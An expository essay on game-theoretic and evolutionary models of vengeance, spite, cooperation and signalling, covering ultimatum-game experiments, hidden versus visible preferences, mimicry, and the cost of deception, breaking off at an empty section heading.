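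A more important restriction is that people must know the make-up of their group. Huck and Oechssler call this a demanding assumption, though they conjecture that it would be enough for people to learn of changes one period late. This seems plausible in a band of fifteen people, but where strangers trade by post, proposers would probably notice a rise in vindictive responders only after many rejections.

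### What rejections in the laboratory show

Huck and Oechssler wanted to explain a well-known pattern in experiments. They report figures that Harrison and McCabe compiled in 1992 from three studies, including a 1982 study by Güth and two colleagues. In these studies, 43% of proposers offered an equal split, and responders rejected more than 52% of offers below a quarter of the money.

The rejections show that many people will give up money rather than accept a small share. Huck and Oechssler cite 1995 experiments by Bolton and Zwick in which responders did this even in one-off or anonymous games, where a reputation for rejecting low offers couldn't get them better ones later. Learning during the experiment also can't explain rejections in the first round, so people seem to arrive at the laboratory already willing to reject low offers.

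It is less clear that they want revenge. In a model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt that Noeske describes, people dislike having less than others, whoever is responsible. In the small ultimatum game, accepting 0.1 leaves a responder 1.8 behind the proposer, so anyone who minds each unit of that gap more than losing about 0.056 will reject. Letting a lottery choose the split could separate the two motives. A person who only disliked being behind would still reject an unfair result, while a vindictive person would have no wrongdoer to punish.

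The 43% of offers that were equal are even weaker evidence of proposers' motives. With a rejection rate above 52%, a proposer who asked for nearly all the money would average less than 48% of it. An equal split brings 50% if the responder accepts, so an entirely selfish proposer could have good reason to offer one. In Huck and Oechssler's model, all fair offers come from this fear of rejection rather than a wish to be fair. But a generous proposer would make the same offer, so we can't distinguish the two motives from these figures.

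The laboratory results also fit several accounts of how a taste for rejection might have evolved. Responders would have gained from it if proposers could see their type, as in Güth and Yaari's model, or if they lived in small enough groups. The small-group account best explains the rejection of very low offers. If the unfair offer were a fifth of the cake, ε would be 0.4 and the group would need fewer than five members, while an offer of 5% would require fewer than 20. People in experiments turn down offers well above 5%, so this account works only if the preference carries over from the situations in which it evolved. Huck and Oechssler accept this, and expect people who have acquired a taste for punishing unfairness to act on it even where it brings no advantage.

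In other experiments, people behave much more like materialists. Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2007), in *Reciprocity*, point out that self-interest explains behaviour in market games well, and they ask which environments produce each kind of conduct. The same person could act like a materialist in a market and vindictively as a responder in an ultimatum game. In a market with many sellers, a buyer who angrily rejects a bad price may do the seller little harm, since someone else can buy the goods, whereas a single responder in the ultimatum game can leave the proposer with nothing by rejecting the offer.

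## What survives when every preference is allowed, seen or unseen

Huck and Oechssler let vindictive responders compete only with materialists. In such a model, a type may look stable just because the modeller left out a competitor that would have beaten it. Around 2000, economists began to study what happens when newcomers can have any utility function. The answer again depends mainly on whether people can see one another's preferences.

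### Hidden preferences and materialist behaviour

When two materialists fish the same lake in Alger's example, each puts in an effort of 4 and earns 16. Suppose a spiteful woman, who subtracts half her neighbour's payoff from her own, joins a large population of materialists who can't tell her apart. Her neighbour expects another materialist and puts in 4. She puts in 4.5, to leave him less, and earns 15.75. Her extra fishing lowers his earnings too, but few materialists meet her, so their average stays very close to 16 and her type declines.

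In a population of equally spiteful people, each person puts in about 4.44 and earns 14.81. A materialist newcomer whom nobody recognises as one puts in 3.89 and earns 15.12, so materialists spread.

The general argument has four steps:

1. Newcomers are rare and nobody can recognise them, so residents behave towards them as they do towards one another.
2. A newcomer's material payoff therefore depends only on how well their own action does against the residents' usual behaviour.
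3. If some other action would earn more against that behaviour than the residents' own, a newcomer who wants to take it will outperform them. A materialist would want to, and so would someone who simply enjoys that action.
4. Residents can therefore last only if their behaviour is a materially best reply to itself, which makes it a Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs.

Ely and Yilankaya (2001), in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, showed that people with hidden preferences end up behaving as if they cared only about material payoff. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, found that materialists can resist other types in a finite population if it is large enough. Huck and Oechssler's group of ten was too small. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, confirmed that a stable outcome must be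 a Nash equilibrium, and showed that a *strict* equilibrium, in which any player who changed strategy would be worse off, is always stable when preferences are hidden.

These results concern behaviour, and several motives can produce the same behaviour. A man who doesn't care about fish but likes to exert an effort of exactly 4 will earn 16 on this lake, just as a materialist would. Alger calls such types behavioural alikes, and selection can't remove them as long as they behave the same way.

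The game between the thief and the farmer has two Nash equilibria in material payoffs. Either the thief steals and the farmer does nothing, or the thief stays at home because the farmer would burn his barn. Deterrence is an equilibrium because the farmer loses nothing by being ready to retaliate if the thief never steals. So a population in which more than two thirds of farmers are vindictive could stay at the deterrence equilibrium even when preferences are hidden.

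But this equilibrium isn't strict, since a materialist farmer would do equally well in it. Nothing prevents the share of farmers with hidden vindictive preferences from drifting down, and occasional thefts would push it down. If one thief in a hundred steals by mistake, a vindictive farmer spends 2 on revenge one time in a hundred and averages 0.02 less than a materialist.

### Why materialists lose when preferences are visible

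If the materialist on the lake can see that his neighbour is spiteful, he cuts his effort to 3.87, and she earns 16.02 instead of 15.75. This is slightly more than the 16 that materialists earn with one another, which is enough for her type to spread.

Milder spite does better. Her stronger spite makes her overfish, which lowers her material payoff by about 0.27, while his retreat raises it by about 0.29. If she subtracted only a tenth of his payoff, the overfishing would lower her material payoff by 0.011 and his retreat would raise it by 0.054. Spite a fifth as strong causes about a twenty-fourth of the loss but brings nearly a fifth of the gain. A small departure from a materially best choice reduces a person's payoff very little, so almost any visible bias that moves the other person in a useful direction will raise that payoff if the bias is weak enough.

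The same reasoning applies far beyond fishing. In *The Dynamic Evolution of Preferences*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) looked for general conditions governing how preferences evolve, and applied their results to overconfidence and to concern for other people's payoffs. As Alger reports, their work implies that newcomers with visible preferences can invade a population of materialists in practically any game where actions vary continuously and payoffs change smoothly with them, which excludes games with only two or three possible actions. In *What to Maximize if You Must*, they likewise found that selection fails to eliminate such biases in a wide variety of games.

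Which bias spreads depends on the game. Suppose people can differ only in a fixed weight that they attach to the other's payoff. In games with the lake's form, where the material payoff is (*m* + *ky*)*x* − *x*², the stable weight is

*k* / (2 − *k*).

On the lake, the neighbour's fishing lowers the return on one's own, so *k* is −1/2 and the stable weight is −0.2. If the neighbour's effort raised the return, with *k* at 1/2, the stable weight would be +1/3 and selection would produce altruists. In *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, Possajennikov (1999) found that spite was stable for a large set of parameters in games with quadratic payoffs of this kind, but that only selfish preferences were stable when preferences were hidden.

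### The secret handshake

People in a population with the stable weight of −0.2 earn less than they could. Each puts in an effort of 4.17 and earns about 15.6. If both fished at 3.33, each would earn 16.67, the most two people can each get from this lake when they fish equally hard. Economists call such an outcome *efficient*.

Arthur Robson described a way out of inefficient equilibria in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games* (1990). In the stag hunt, a population of hare hunters earns 1 each, and ordinary stag hunters can't invade it in small numbers because they almost never meet one another. Robson's newcomers recognize one another by a secret handshake. Two newcomers who meet hunt stag and earn 3 each, while a newcomer who meets a resident hunts hare and earns 1. If newcomers make up a share ε of the population, they average 1 + 2ε and the residents average 1, so the newcomers do better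 at any share.

Dekel and colleagues obtained a similar result with visible preferences. Residents can recognise newcomers but care only about what each side does, so they have no reason to change their behaviour as long as a newcomer behaves towards them as another resident would. On the lake, newcomers could put in 4.17 with spiteful residents and 3.33 with one another, earning the same as the residents in mixed encounters and more among themselves.

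The newcomers need rather odd preferences to behave like this. The simplest example is complete indifference to outcomes, which makes any way of playing a best reply. It is hard to see why indifferent people would coordinate so neatly, but Dekel and colleagues asked whether residents could resist every possible newcomer, and an inefficient population can't resist these.

They concluded that when every preference over outcomes is allowed, selection under full observation favours efficiency rather than spite or altruism as such. Spite was stable in earlier models because they included only people who put a fixed weight on the other's payoff. None of those people could fish hard with spiteful neighbours and moderately with each other.

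However, efficiency does not guarantee stability. Materialists in the small ultimatum game already divide the whole cake, which is efficient, yet visibly vindictive responders displace them. A population of vindictive responders is also efficient, because nobody rejects an offer and so no threat is carried out. Burning a barn, by contrast, leaves both sides materially worse off, so a population that regularly took revenge would be vulnerable to newcomers who did not.

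### Cooperating only with a certain cooperator

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two people choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other person does, so everyone ends up defecting when preferences are hidden. When preferences are visible, newcomers who cooperate only with each other can invade a population of defectors, and only a population that cooperates fully can last.

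Unconditional cooperators would lose to any defector. More cautious people might cooperate with anyone who cooperates at least nine times in ten. But a newcomer who defects exactly one time in ten would earn 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1 against them, more than the 2 they earn with one another. If they tolerated only one defection in a hundred, a newcomer could exploit that too.

The stable type cooperates only with a partner who is certain to cooperate. A player of this type gets no more satisfaction from exploiting a cooperator than from cooperating with him, and she prefers to defect if there is any risk that her partner will defect. Anyone who defects even occasionally earns at most 1 against her.

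She behaves like the vindictive farmer in that both treat people badly only if those people would treat them badly. But the farmer's hostility lowers his own payoff, while she would earn more if she defected against cooperators too.

Her strictness also makes cooperation fragile. Suppose everyone has a 99% chance of seeing the other's type, and a few people arrive who always defect. A resident who fails to see her partner's type can't be sure he will cooperate, so she defects. A resident who sees that her partner is also a resident knows that he may defect because he failed to see her type, so she defects too. A more tolerant population would survive these defectors, but newcomers who defected just rarely enough to be tolerated could invade it. Dekel and colleagues therefore found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is stable only under perfect observation.

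### One glimpse in ten

Imperfect observation ruins cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but it can help players escape a bad equilibrium in another game. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, two players each earn 6 if both choose A and 2 if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A earns 0 and the one who chose B earns 5.

With hidden preferences, a population that always plays B is stable, because anyone who switched to A would earn 0 instead of 2. Now suppose each player has an independent 10% chance of seeing the other's type. Newcomers play B unless they see that the other player is also a newcomer, in which case they play A. Against residents they always play B and earn 2, as residents do. Among themselves they do slightly better:

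| In a match between two newcomers | Chance | Average payoff | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both see the other's type | 0.01 | 6 | 0.06 |
| Only one sees it | 0.18 | 2.5 | 0.45 |
| Neither sees it | 0.81 | 2 | 1.62 |
| **Total** | | | **2.13** |

Since 2.13 is more than 2, the newcomers spread. If *p* is the chance of seeing the other's type, their gain over the residents in these matches is *p* + 3*p*², which is positive for any *p* above zero. An equilibrium that is safe when players never see each other's types therefore fails when they have even a small chance of seeing them.

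Successful coordination contributes little to this gain, because both players recognise each other only one time in a hundred. Most of the gain comes from matches in which one newcomer plays A and the other, who hasn't recognised her, plays B. They earn 0 and 5, an average of 2.5, which is more than 2. If the 5 were a 3, these mismatches would average 1.5. The newcomers would then earn 1.95 among themselves, and this handshake would work only if they recognised each other more than 20% of the time.

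The example also assumes that players who observe another's preferences never misread them. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that if the signal about the other player's preferences is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium is stable, however often the signal arrives. Errors hurt newcomers because they are rare and mostly meet residents. Suppose newcomers make up 1% of the population in the original game and always recognise each other, but mistake one resident in twenty for a newcomer. They gain 4 from playing A together in one match out of a hundred, or 0.04 per match. They lose 2 from playing A against a resident by mistake in about one match out of twenty, or about 0.10 per match, so their type declines.

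### Hostility towards outsiders

Dekel and colleagues assumed that people care about what both players do but not about who the other player is. In *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, Herold and Kuzmics (2009) dropped this assumption but kept almost everything else in the model, and the efficiency result no longer held.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, suppose that when two residents meet, both cooperate one time in ten and both defect otherwise. They average 1.10, below the efficient payoff of 2. If residents cared only about outcomes, newcomers who used a handshake to recognise and cooperate with one another could invade. But these residents want to minimise the payoff of anyone who isn't one of them, so they always defect against newcomers, who then earn at most 1 from them. Newcomers may still earn 2 from one another, but residents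 earn more on average as long as newcomers make up less than about 9% of the population.

Herold and Kuzmics proved that, with perfect or nearly perfect observation, this kind of hostility can sustain any symmetric outcome that gives people more than they could guarantee themselves against a hostile opponent. In this prisoner's dilemma, that means any average payoff above 1. Residents in this game need only recognise that a newcomer is an outsider, because defecting harms him whatever his preferences are.

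People who care only about outcomes are vulnerable in another way. In a population of cooperators who defect against anyone unreliable, a new type may appear that behaves identically but admires a third type nobody has met yet and would do anything to benefit it. This preference doesn't affect the admirers' payoffs until the third type appears, so they may eventually become the majority by chance. If the third type then appears and defects, its members earn close to 3 per match, while the admirers earn close to 2 among themselves. Herold and Kuzmics use this argument for games in which exploiting others can bring more than the efficient payoff. It is unclear how often this would happen, since the admirers must replace everyone else before the type they admire appears.

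The hostile type in their proof is closer to spiteful than vindictive, because outsiders can't escape its hostility by behaving well. Herold and Kuzmics consider such hostility an unfortunate but common human trait, and suggest that it could let separate societies play the same game in very different ways. They concede that with visible preferences, the indirect evolutionary approach has "almost no predictive power" about outcomes, beyond this minimum payoff. A society of visible avengers could be stable under these conditions, but so could a society without revenge. To predict revenge, a model must include some reason why only certain preferences are possible or visible.

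### Meeting one's own kind

The results for hidden preferences assume that people meet at random, but people often deal with relatives, neighbours or members of their own faith, who are more likely to share their preferences. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) measure this tendency with an *index of assortativity*, the chance that someone with a rare preference will meet another person who has it. The index is 0 under random matching and 1 if people meet only those who share their preferences.

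They found that even with hidden preferences, selection then favours a partly moral type that they call *homo moralis*. Such a person maximises

(1 − κ)·π(*x*, *y*) + κ·π(*x*, *x*),

where π(*x*, *y*) is her material payoff when she does *x* and the other person does *y*. The second term is what she would earn if the other person did the same as she does. The stable value of κ, her degree of morality, equals the index of assortativity. Under random matching it is 0, which makes her a materialist.

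With an index of 1/4, people on the lake end up putting in an effort of 3.81 and earning 16.33. A few hidden materialists would put in about 4.03. They would benefit from a neighbour's restraint in three quarters of their encounters, but in the other quarter they would meet another materialist who overfished as they did. They would earn 16.27 on average, less than the others, so their numbers would decline.

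None of this helps hidden vengefulness much. In the small ultimatum game, suppose a few vindictive people join a population of materialists and meet their own kind with probability *r*. If *r* is below 47%, they make unfair offers when they propose, which their own kind rejects. As responders they reject every offer and get nothing. They average 0.95(1 − *r*), while the materialists average 1. If *r* is higher, they make fair offers but still reject the unfair offers they receive from materialists. They then average (1 + *r*)/2, which is less than 1 unless they never meet a materialist.

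Alger and Weibull note that homo moralis may reject positive offers in ultimatum games. But her utility function includes no preference for harming anyone, so a rejection in the laboratory need not be revenge.

### Habits and the cost of thinking

Visible spite helped the spiteful fisher on the lake because the materialist responded to it. Against someone who always put in 4 out of habit, being recognised would not have helped her. She would have earned 15.75, just as she did when nobody could recognise her.

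DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton (2022), in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, added such fixed habits to games of this kind. Spite and altruism were then no longer uniquely stable. A population that put in 4 from habit could last too, although materialists who adjusted their behaviour could drift into it. A population with the stable degree of spite couldn't keep out people who put in 4.17 from habit, because they behaved and earned the same as the spiteful.

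Adjusting to each opponent presumably takes more thought than following a habit. If this lowers fitness even slightly, people with a habit of 4.17 do better than the spiteful residents they imitate. Once the habit is widespread, others can gain by fishing somewhat less, and the only stable outcome is a habit of 4, the materialist equilibrium. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved this for a class of games that includes the lake.

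The same costs can block the secret handshake. In the earlier example, the population always plays B and newcomers recognise each other one time in ten. If newcomers make up 1% of the population, their advantage of 0.13 in matches with each other is worth only 0.0013 per match overall. They bear the cost of telling people apart in every match, so a cost above 0.0013 would wipe out their advantage. A smaller group would gain even less. Inefficient outcomes may therefore be more durable than Dekel and colleagues' result implies.

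Spite and altruism can return when people play several games, because relying on habits then means learning a separate one for each game. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten players who faced two different games. Strategies that computed a best reply carried a penalty of 0.00001, and each number that a strategy relied on, whether a habitual effort or a weight on the other's payoff, carried a penalty of up to 0.002. A single weight could guide behaviour in both games, whereas a strategy with a habit for each game incurred the second penalty twice. When that penalty was high enough, most populations settled on a single weight for both games. The weight was negative where the other player's effort was usually harmful and positive where it was usually helpful.

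DiGiovanni and colleagues set the penalty at about the lowest level that would reliably produce this result, which was at least a hundred times the penalty for computing a best reply. They acknowledge that this may look unrealistic, but argue that learning a habit for every new situation could well be much more demanding than developing a general ability to reason. They suggest that AI systems trained together might acquire spite or altruism for similar reasons, since training often penalises complex strategies.

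They also apply the idea to punishment. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in 1992 that people who punish both wrongdoers and anyone who fails to punish wrongdoers can keep almost any behaviour stable. But these people have to work out what counts as wrongdoing, and as punishment, in every game they play. If following the rules earns only slightly more than breaking them and taking the punishment, someone who ignores the rules and saves the mental effort could do better overall.

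## Emotional signals and the people who fake them

Most of the theorists so far assumed how well people can see one another's preferences. The economist Robert Frank suggested that people can see them at all because emotions show. A blush may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but Frank (1987) argued in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that a reputation as a blusher can be a great advantage in situations that require trust.

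Frank's 1988 book, *Passions Within Reason*, treats emotions as commitment devices. In the summary by Collins (2012), *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, guilt keeps people from cheating and anger makes them punish cheats, even when a cool calculation favours doing otherwise. The book opens with some Hatfields massacring some McCoys, an act that Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* describes as irrational and self-defeating for the killers. On Frank's account, a violent temper could still benefit its owner, because people who notice it will be more reluctant to offend them.

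An employee can earn more by being visibly honest than by stealing. In *The Rational Bully*, the economist David Friedman argues that an employee's dishonesty normally costs the employer more than the employee gains, because the employer loses what is stolen and also pays to watch him. An employer who could read people's characters would therefore pay honest workers a premium larger than what they could have stolen. Friedman thinks employers can read character to some extent, because our preferences are "written on our foreheads, with a somewhat blurry crayon".

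### Why some cheats remain

Frank's formal model concerns trustworthiness rather than revenge. Harrington (1989) published a comment on it, and Frank replied. The prisoner's dilemma from the previous section illustrates the model's logic. Two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose cooperators always cooperate and defectors always defect, so people can choose only whom to deal with.

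If everyone's type is obvious, cooperators deal only with one another and earn 2. Defectors can deal only with other defectors, so they earn 1 and die out.

If people can't see each other's type, they pair off at random. When a share *h* of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 2*h* on average and a defector earns 3*h* + (1 − *h*) = 1 + 2*h*. Defectors always average 1 more, so this time the cooperators die out.

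Now suppose that people can tell cooperators from defectors only by looking closely, which takes time and attention worth 0.5. A cooperator who looks can find another cooperator and earn 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. One who trusts whoever comes along still averages 2*h*, so every cooperator looks when fewer than 75% of people cooperate. Defectors then have nobody to cheat, so they earn 1 and cooperators become more common. Above 75%, nobody looks. If 80% of people cooperate, for example, cooperators average 1.6 and defectors 2.6, so defectors spread.

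The population therefore moves towards 75% cooperators from either side. At 75%, cooperators earn 1.5 whether they look or not, and defectors earn the same if two thirds of cooperators look. A defector then meets a cooperator who doesn't look one time in four and is otherwise paired with another defector, which gives an average of 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5.

Lowering the payoff that cooperators lose by looking reduces the number of defectors but doesn't eliminate them. In this example, the share of defectors is half that loss, so a loss of 0.1 would leave 5%. If the loss were more than 1, cooperators who looked would earn less than defectors, and cooperation would collapse.

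Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* argues backward from the survival of dishonest people. It reasons that defectors who could cheat only one another would have died out, so those who remain must be able to get away with preying on the honest. This seems a little hasty because it treats honesty as a fixed trait, when many people are honest with their friends but less so with the tax office.

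The example also assumes that people start and stop looking as soon as it suits them. In the model by Güth, Kliemt and Peleg, the ability to detect types spreads or declines only over generations, so the population never settles at its balance point.

Another assumption is that a close look always reveals who is a cooperator. Suppose instead that looking is free but unreliable. Four in five cooperators have an honest face, and so does one in five defectors. A cooperator can turn down a deal and earn 1 on her own, so she should deal with an honest-looking stranger only if he is at least 50% likely to be a cooperator. When cooperators are 1% of the population, an honest face raises that likelihood from 1% to about 4%. Cooperators therefore deal with nobody, so an honest face does them no good. It begins to help only when they reach 20% of the population, and they would need some other way to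 become that common, such as living near one another.

### A scowl instead of a blush

When the trait is vindictiveness, potential wrongdoers are the ones who benefit from checking for it. The thief in the earlier example can steal goods worth 4, but loses a barn worth 6 if the farmer is vindictive. Suppose he can first pay 0.5 to learn the farmer's type. If a share *q* of farmers is vindictive, his average payoff is 4 − 6*q* if he robs without checking, 4(1 − *q*) − 0.5 if he checks and robs only materialists, and 0 if he stays at home.

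| Share of vindictive farmers | What thieves do | Payoff of a vindictive farmer | Payoff of a materialist farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | Rob everyone | −6 | −4 |
| 25% to 87.5% | Look, then rob materialists | 0 | −4 |
| Above 87.5% | Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

In the middle range, vindictive farmers do better than materialist ones, and their share rises to 87.5%. Thieves then stop looking, as honest people did in the trust example. There, defectors then earned more than cooperators, but here materialist farmers only catch up with vindictive ones, because an honest person gives up a gain in every deal, while a vindictive person takes a loss only when someone provokes him.

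Occasional thefts by mistake then push the vindictive share back down, as in the previous section. When it falls to 87.5%, thieves start looking again, which restores the advantage of being vindictive. In the long run, the population is again a mix of types.

Vindictive farmers can't spread from small numbers here, since thieves don't look at all when fewer than a quarter of farmers are vindictive. But they have an advantage over honest people because a threat can work even if it is probably empty. A thief who might lose a barn worth 40 will stay away if there is more than a 10% chance that the farmer is vindictive. Suppose looking is free and a scowl is as unreliable as the honest face in the earlier example. A scowl then deters thieves who might lose a barn worth 6 only if at least a third of farmers are vindictive, but less than 3% is enough if the barn is worth 40.

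### Learning to scowl

A *mimic* is someone who looks vindictive but doesn't bear the cost of taking revenge. Suppose every vindictive farmer scowls and some materialists learn to scowl too. If the barn is again worth 6, a thief will leave scowling farmers alone as long as more than two thirds of them are vindictive. Mimics then get the same protection as vindictive farmers and avoid the cost of revenge when a thief makes a mistake, so they are likely to become more common. Once the vindictive share falls below two thirds, thieves rob every farmer who scowls. Vindictive farmers lose 6 and mimics lose 4, so the signal becomes even less reliable.

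The economist Larry Samuelson raised this problem for the indirect evolutionary approach in 2001. He and Arthur Robson later argued that the approach will remain incomplete until it models how the signals, and people's reactions to them, evolve along with preferences. For example, tightened lips may well reveal anger, but both the movement and its connection with anger evolved.

Faking may be difficult because a person gives off so many signals at once. Friedman points out that voice, face and body movements all reveal something about what a person is thinking, so someone who wants to seem hot-tempered has to control them all. Honest senders, however, don't always have to sacrifice something to signal. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, constructed examples in which they sacrifice nothing and the signals are still honest, although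 the sender's and receiver's interests conflict.

A signal that is hard to fake today might become easier to fake. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes a possible arms race between the ability to read other people's minds and the ability to manipulate them. The race could end in a standoff in which both sides must keep investing to maintain their positions, or one ability could gain an advantage over the other. Daniel Friedman and Nirvikar Singh argue that vengefulness may survive as long as observation is somewhat informative. People can also fake toughness through their record, which requires no acting ability.

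### What deception costs

Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, let the ability to deceive evolve together with preferences. Each person inherits a utility function and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels reduce fitness more. When two people of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If she succeeds, she sees his preferences and can make him believe anything about what she will do, and he chooses sensibly given that belief. If she fails, or if they have the same level, they see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium.

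Their main results concern games in which different outcomes always give different payoffs and different totals. Only an efficient outcome, meaning one with the highest possible total material payoff, can then be stable. If players also have an action that always holds an opponent below the efficient payoff, the efficient outcome is stable under one condition:

*g* ≤ *c*.

Here *g* is the most a person could gain by deviating from the efficient action while everyone else sticks to it. The effective cost of deception, *c*, is the cost of a cognitive level divided by the chance that someone at that level deceives a person at the lowest level. If there are several higher levels, *c* is the smallest of these ratios.

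In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator brings 3 instead of 2, so *g* is 1. Suppose there is one higher cognitive level, which lowers a player's payoff by 0.3. If it lets people deceive cooperators half the time, *c* is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. A few deceivers then average 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 = 2.2, more than the 2 that cooperators earn, so cooperation is unstable. If they succeed only a quarter of the time, *c* is 1.2 and they average 1.95, so cooperation survives. When it does, everyone is at the lowest cognitive level, because a higher level would reduce their payoff without bringing any gain.

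If deception takes too little effort, the game has no stable state. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population would then cycle endlessly between naive cooperation and periods in which people of different cognitive levels coexist and behave inefficiently.

The cooperators in their proof resemble Dekel and colleagues' strict cooperators, and punish anyone who might not cooperate. A deceiver escapes punishment because her victim doesn't know there is anything to punish.

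If everyone plays farmer half the time and thief the other half, Heller and Mohlin's condition implies that deterrence can last among skilled deceivers, but so can a society of thieves and passive victims. Theft only moves goods from one person to another, so the total is the same whether fear keeps thieves at home or they rob farmers who do nothing about it. Both outcomes are efficient, and both are Nash equilibria in material payoffs, so *g* is 0. Both are therefore stable in the weak sense that no small group of newcomers does better, however easy deception is.

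Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is also unstable if people sometimes fail to see each other's preferences, as in the model of Dekel and colleagues. Heller and Mohlin found that this holds however much effort deception takes. An efficient outcome that is a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs does not have this problem.

Deception is deliberately very powerful in this model, since a successful deceiver can choose exactly what her victim believes. An example based on rock-paper-scissors shows how wasteful this ability can be. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. In one stable population, 90% of people give up 1 for a level of sophistication that lets them beat the other 10% every time. Sophisticated people average 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, and naive people also average −0.9 because they lose nine games out of ten. If nobody could deceive, everyone would average 0.

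### Judging strangers by their faces

In 1993, Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can recognise types. People who had spent a short time together did better than chance at predicting who would defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Many later studies have tested whether people can spot cooperators, and their accuracy rates are typically modest but significant, according to *Predictably Angry* (van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues, 2014). However, Charles Efferson and Sonja Vogt concluded in 2013 that people do not accurately predict men's trustworthiness from their faces.

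Recognising a vindictive person may be harder, because anger appears only after a provocation and the observer has to judge beforehand. Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested this with an ultimatum game over €9. They photographed and filmed 131 responders at a Dutch university before telling them about the game. Proposers could offer €5 or €2. All 62 responders who were offered €5 accepted, while 20 of the 69 who were offered €2 refused.

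At another university, 304 observers looked at pairs of these responders, one who had rejected €2 and one who had accepted it. The observers could earn €5 for correctly guessing which was which. Random guesses would have been right half the time.

| What observers saw or judged | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Neutral photographs | 54.8% |
| Silent videos | 51.7% |
| Photographs where the rejecter was among the angriest quarter | 61.8% |
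| Responders who had only said in advance what they would reject | 50.5% |

The result for photographs is very unlikely to be luck, but the result for videos could be. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suspect that the extra information in the videos led observers to rely on irrelevant cues. In the published version, *Predictably angry* (2018), they describe accuracy with photographs as 10% better than random guessing.

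The figure for the angriest responders needs some care because it rests on only seven rejecters. The researchers could measure anger at a low offer directly for only 25 people, and the difference between rejecters and accepters in that group was not statistically significant. For the other 44, they estimated anger from facial asymmetry, the only facial feature that predicted it among the 25. So the observers may have been responding largely to facial asymmetry. Always choosing the more asymmetric face would have been right 69% of the time, considerably better than the observers did.

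A selfish proposer probably could not have used such a weak signal. Offering €2 leaves him with €7 if the responder accepts, and offering €5 leaves him with a certain €4, so the low offer is better unless the chance of rejection exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. Responders actually rejected it 29% of the time. If the proposer could predict with 54.8% accuracy which responders would reject the low offer, those he expected to reject it would do so only about 33% of the time. He would therefore make everyone the low offer, and responders would gain nothing by looking angry. At 61.8% accuracy, the rejection rate among predicted rejecters would be about 40%, still too low. At 69%, it would be about 48%, high enough to make the higher offer to them worthwhile.

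Van Leeuwen and colleagues are more optimistic, partly because Dekel and colleagues showed that observing other people's preferences even rarely can have large effects. But those observations were always accurate, and Pardo's result suggests that a signal this weak may not have the same effect. A better reason for optimism is that people usually have much better evidence about each other than a stranger's neutral photograph, such as having seen a neighbour lose his temper.

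Proposers respond to visible anger, whether or not it is genuine. In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, Reed, DeScioli and Pinker (2014) showed proposers a film clip of a responder together with a written demand. Proposers offered more to an angry face than to a neutral one when the demand was for 70% of the money. The expression made no difference when the demand was for an equal split, which was already credible. But as van Leeuwen and colleagues point out, the people in the clips were actors who never had to decide whether to reject an offer. Proposers therefore offered more to people who had shown no willingness to carry out the threat, which is the response a mimic would want.

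## Vengeance in a trust game where types are seen imperfectly

People can often tell something about how vindictive another person is, but they make mistakes, and a vindictive person may take revenge for an accident. Friedman and Singh (2009), in *Equilibrium vengeance*, included both kinds of error in a model of a large population. They also let the strength of the desire for revenge evolve, whereas Huck and Oechssler's responders either had a taste for revenge or lacked it.

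### How strong revenge must be to deter

The trust game could describe a merchant who can keep her goods at home or send them to an agent abroad. If she keeps them, both earn 0. If she sends them and the agent is honest, both earn 1. If he cheats, he earns 2 and she loses 1. A materialist merchant expects him to cheat, so she keeps her goods and both miss the gains from trade.

Suppose the merchant can harm a cheat afterwards. Each unit of harm lowers her own material payoff by *c*. If she wants revenge with strength *v*, doing harm *h* to a cheat adds *v* ln *h* to her subjective utility, so each further unit of harm satisfies her a little less than the one before. An extra unit is worth *v*/*h* to her and costs her *c*. She therefore stops at

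*h* = *v*/*c*,

which lowers her own payoff by *c* × *v*/*c* = *v*. With *c* = 0.5 and *v* = 2, she takes 4 from the cheat and spends 2 doing it. He ends up with −2 and she ends up with −3.

A cheat gets 2 − *v*/*c* and an honest agent gets 1, so revenge deters cheating only if *v* is greater than *c*. A merchant with *v* = 0.4 would take only 0.8 from the cheat, leaving him with 1.2, so he would cheat her anyway. A larger gain from cheating requires a stronger taste for revenge to deter it. If cheating brought 5 instead of 2, *v* would have to exceed 4*c*.

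An agent who isn't sure of the merchant's type does better by being honest if his expected value of *v*, given everything he has noticed about her, is greater than *c*. For example, if all merchants have a *v* of either 0 or 2, and *c* is 0.5, he will be honest when he thinks there is more than a 25% chance that she is vindictive.

### Accidents and misreadings

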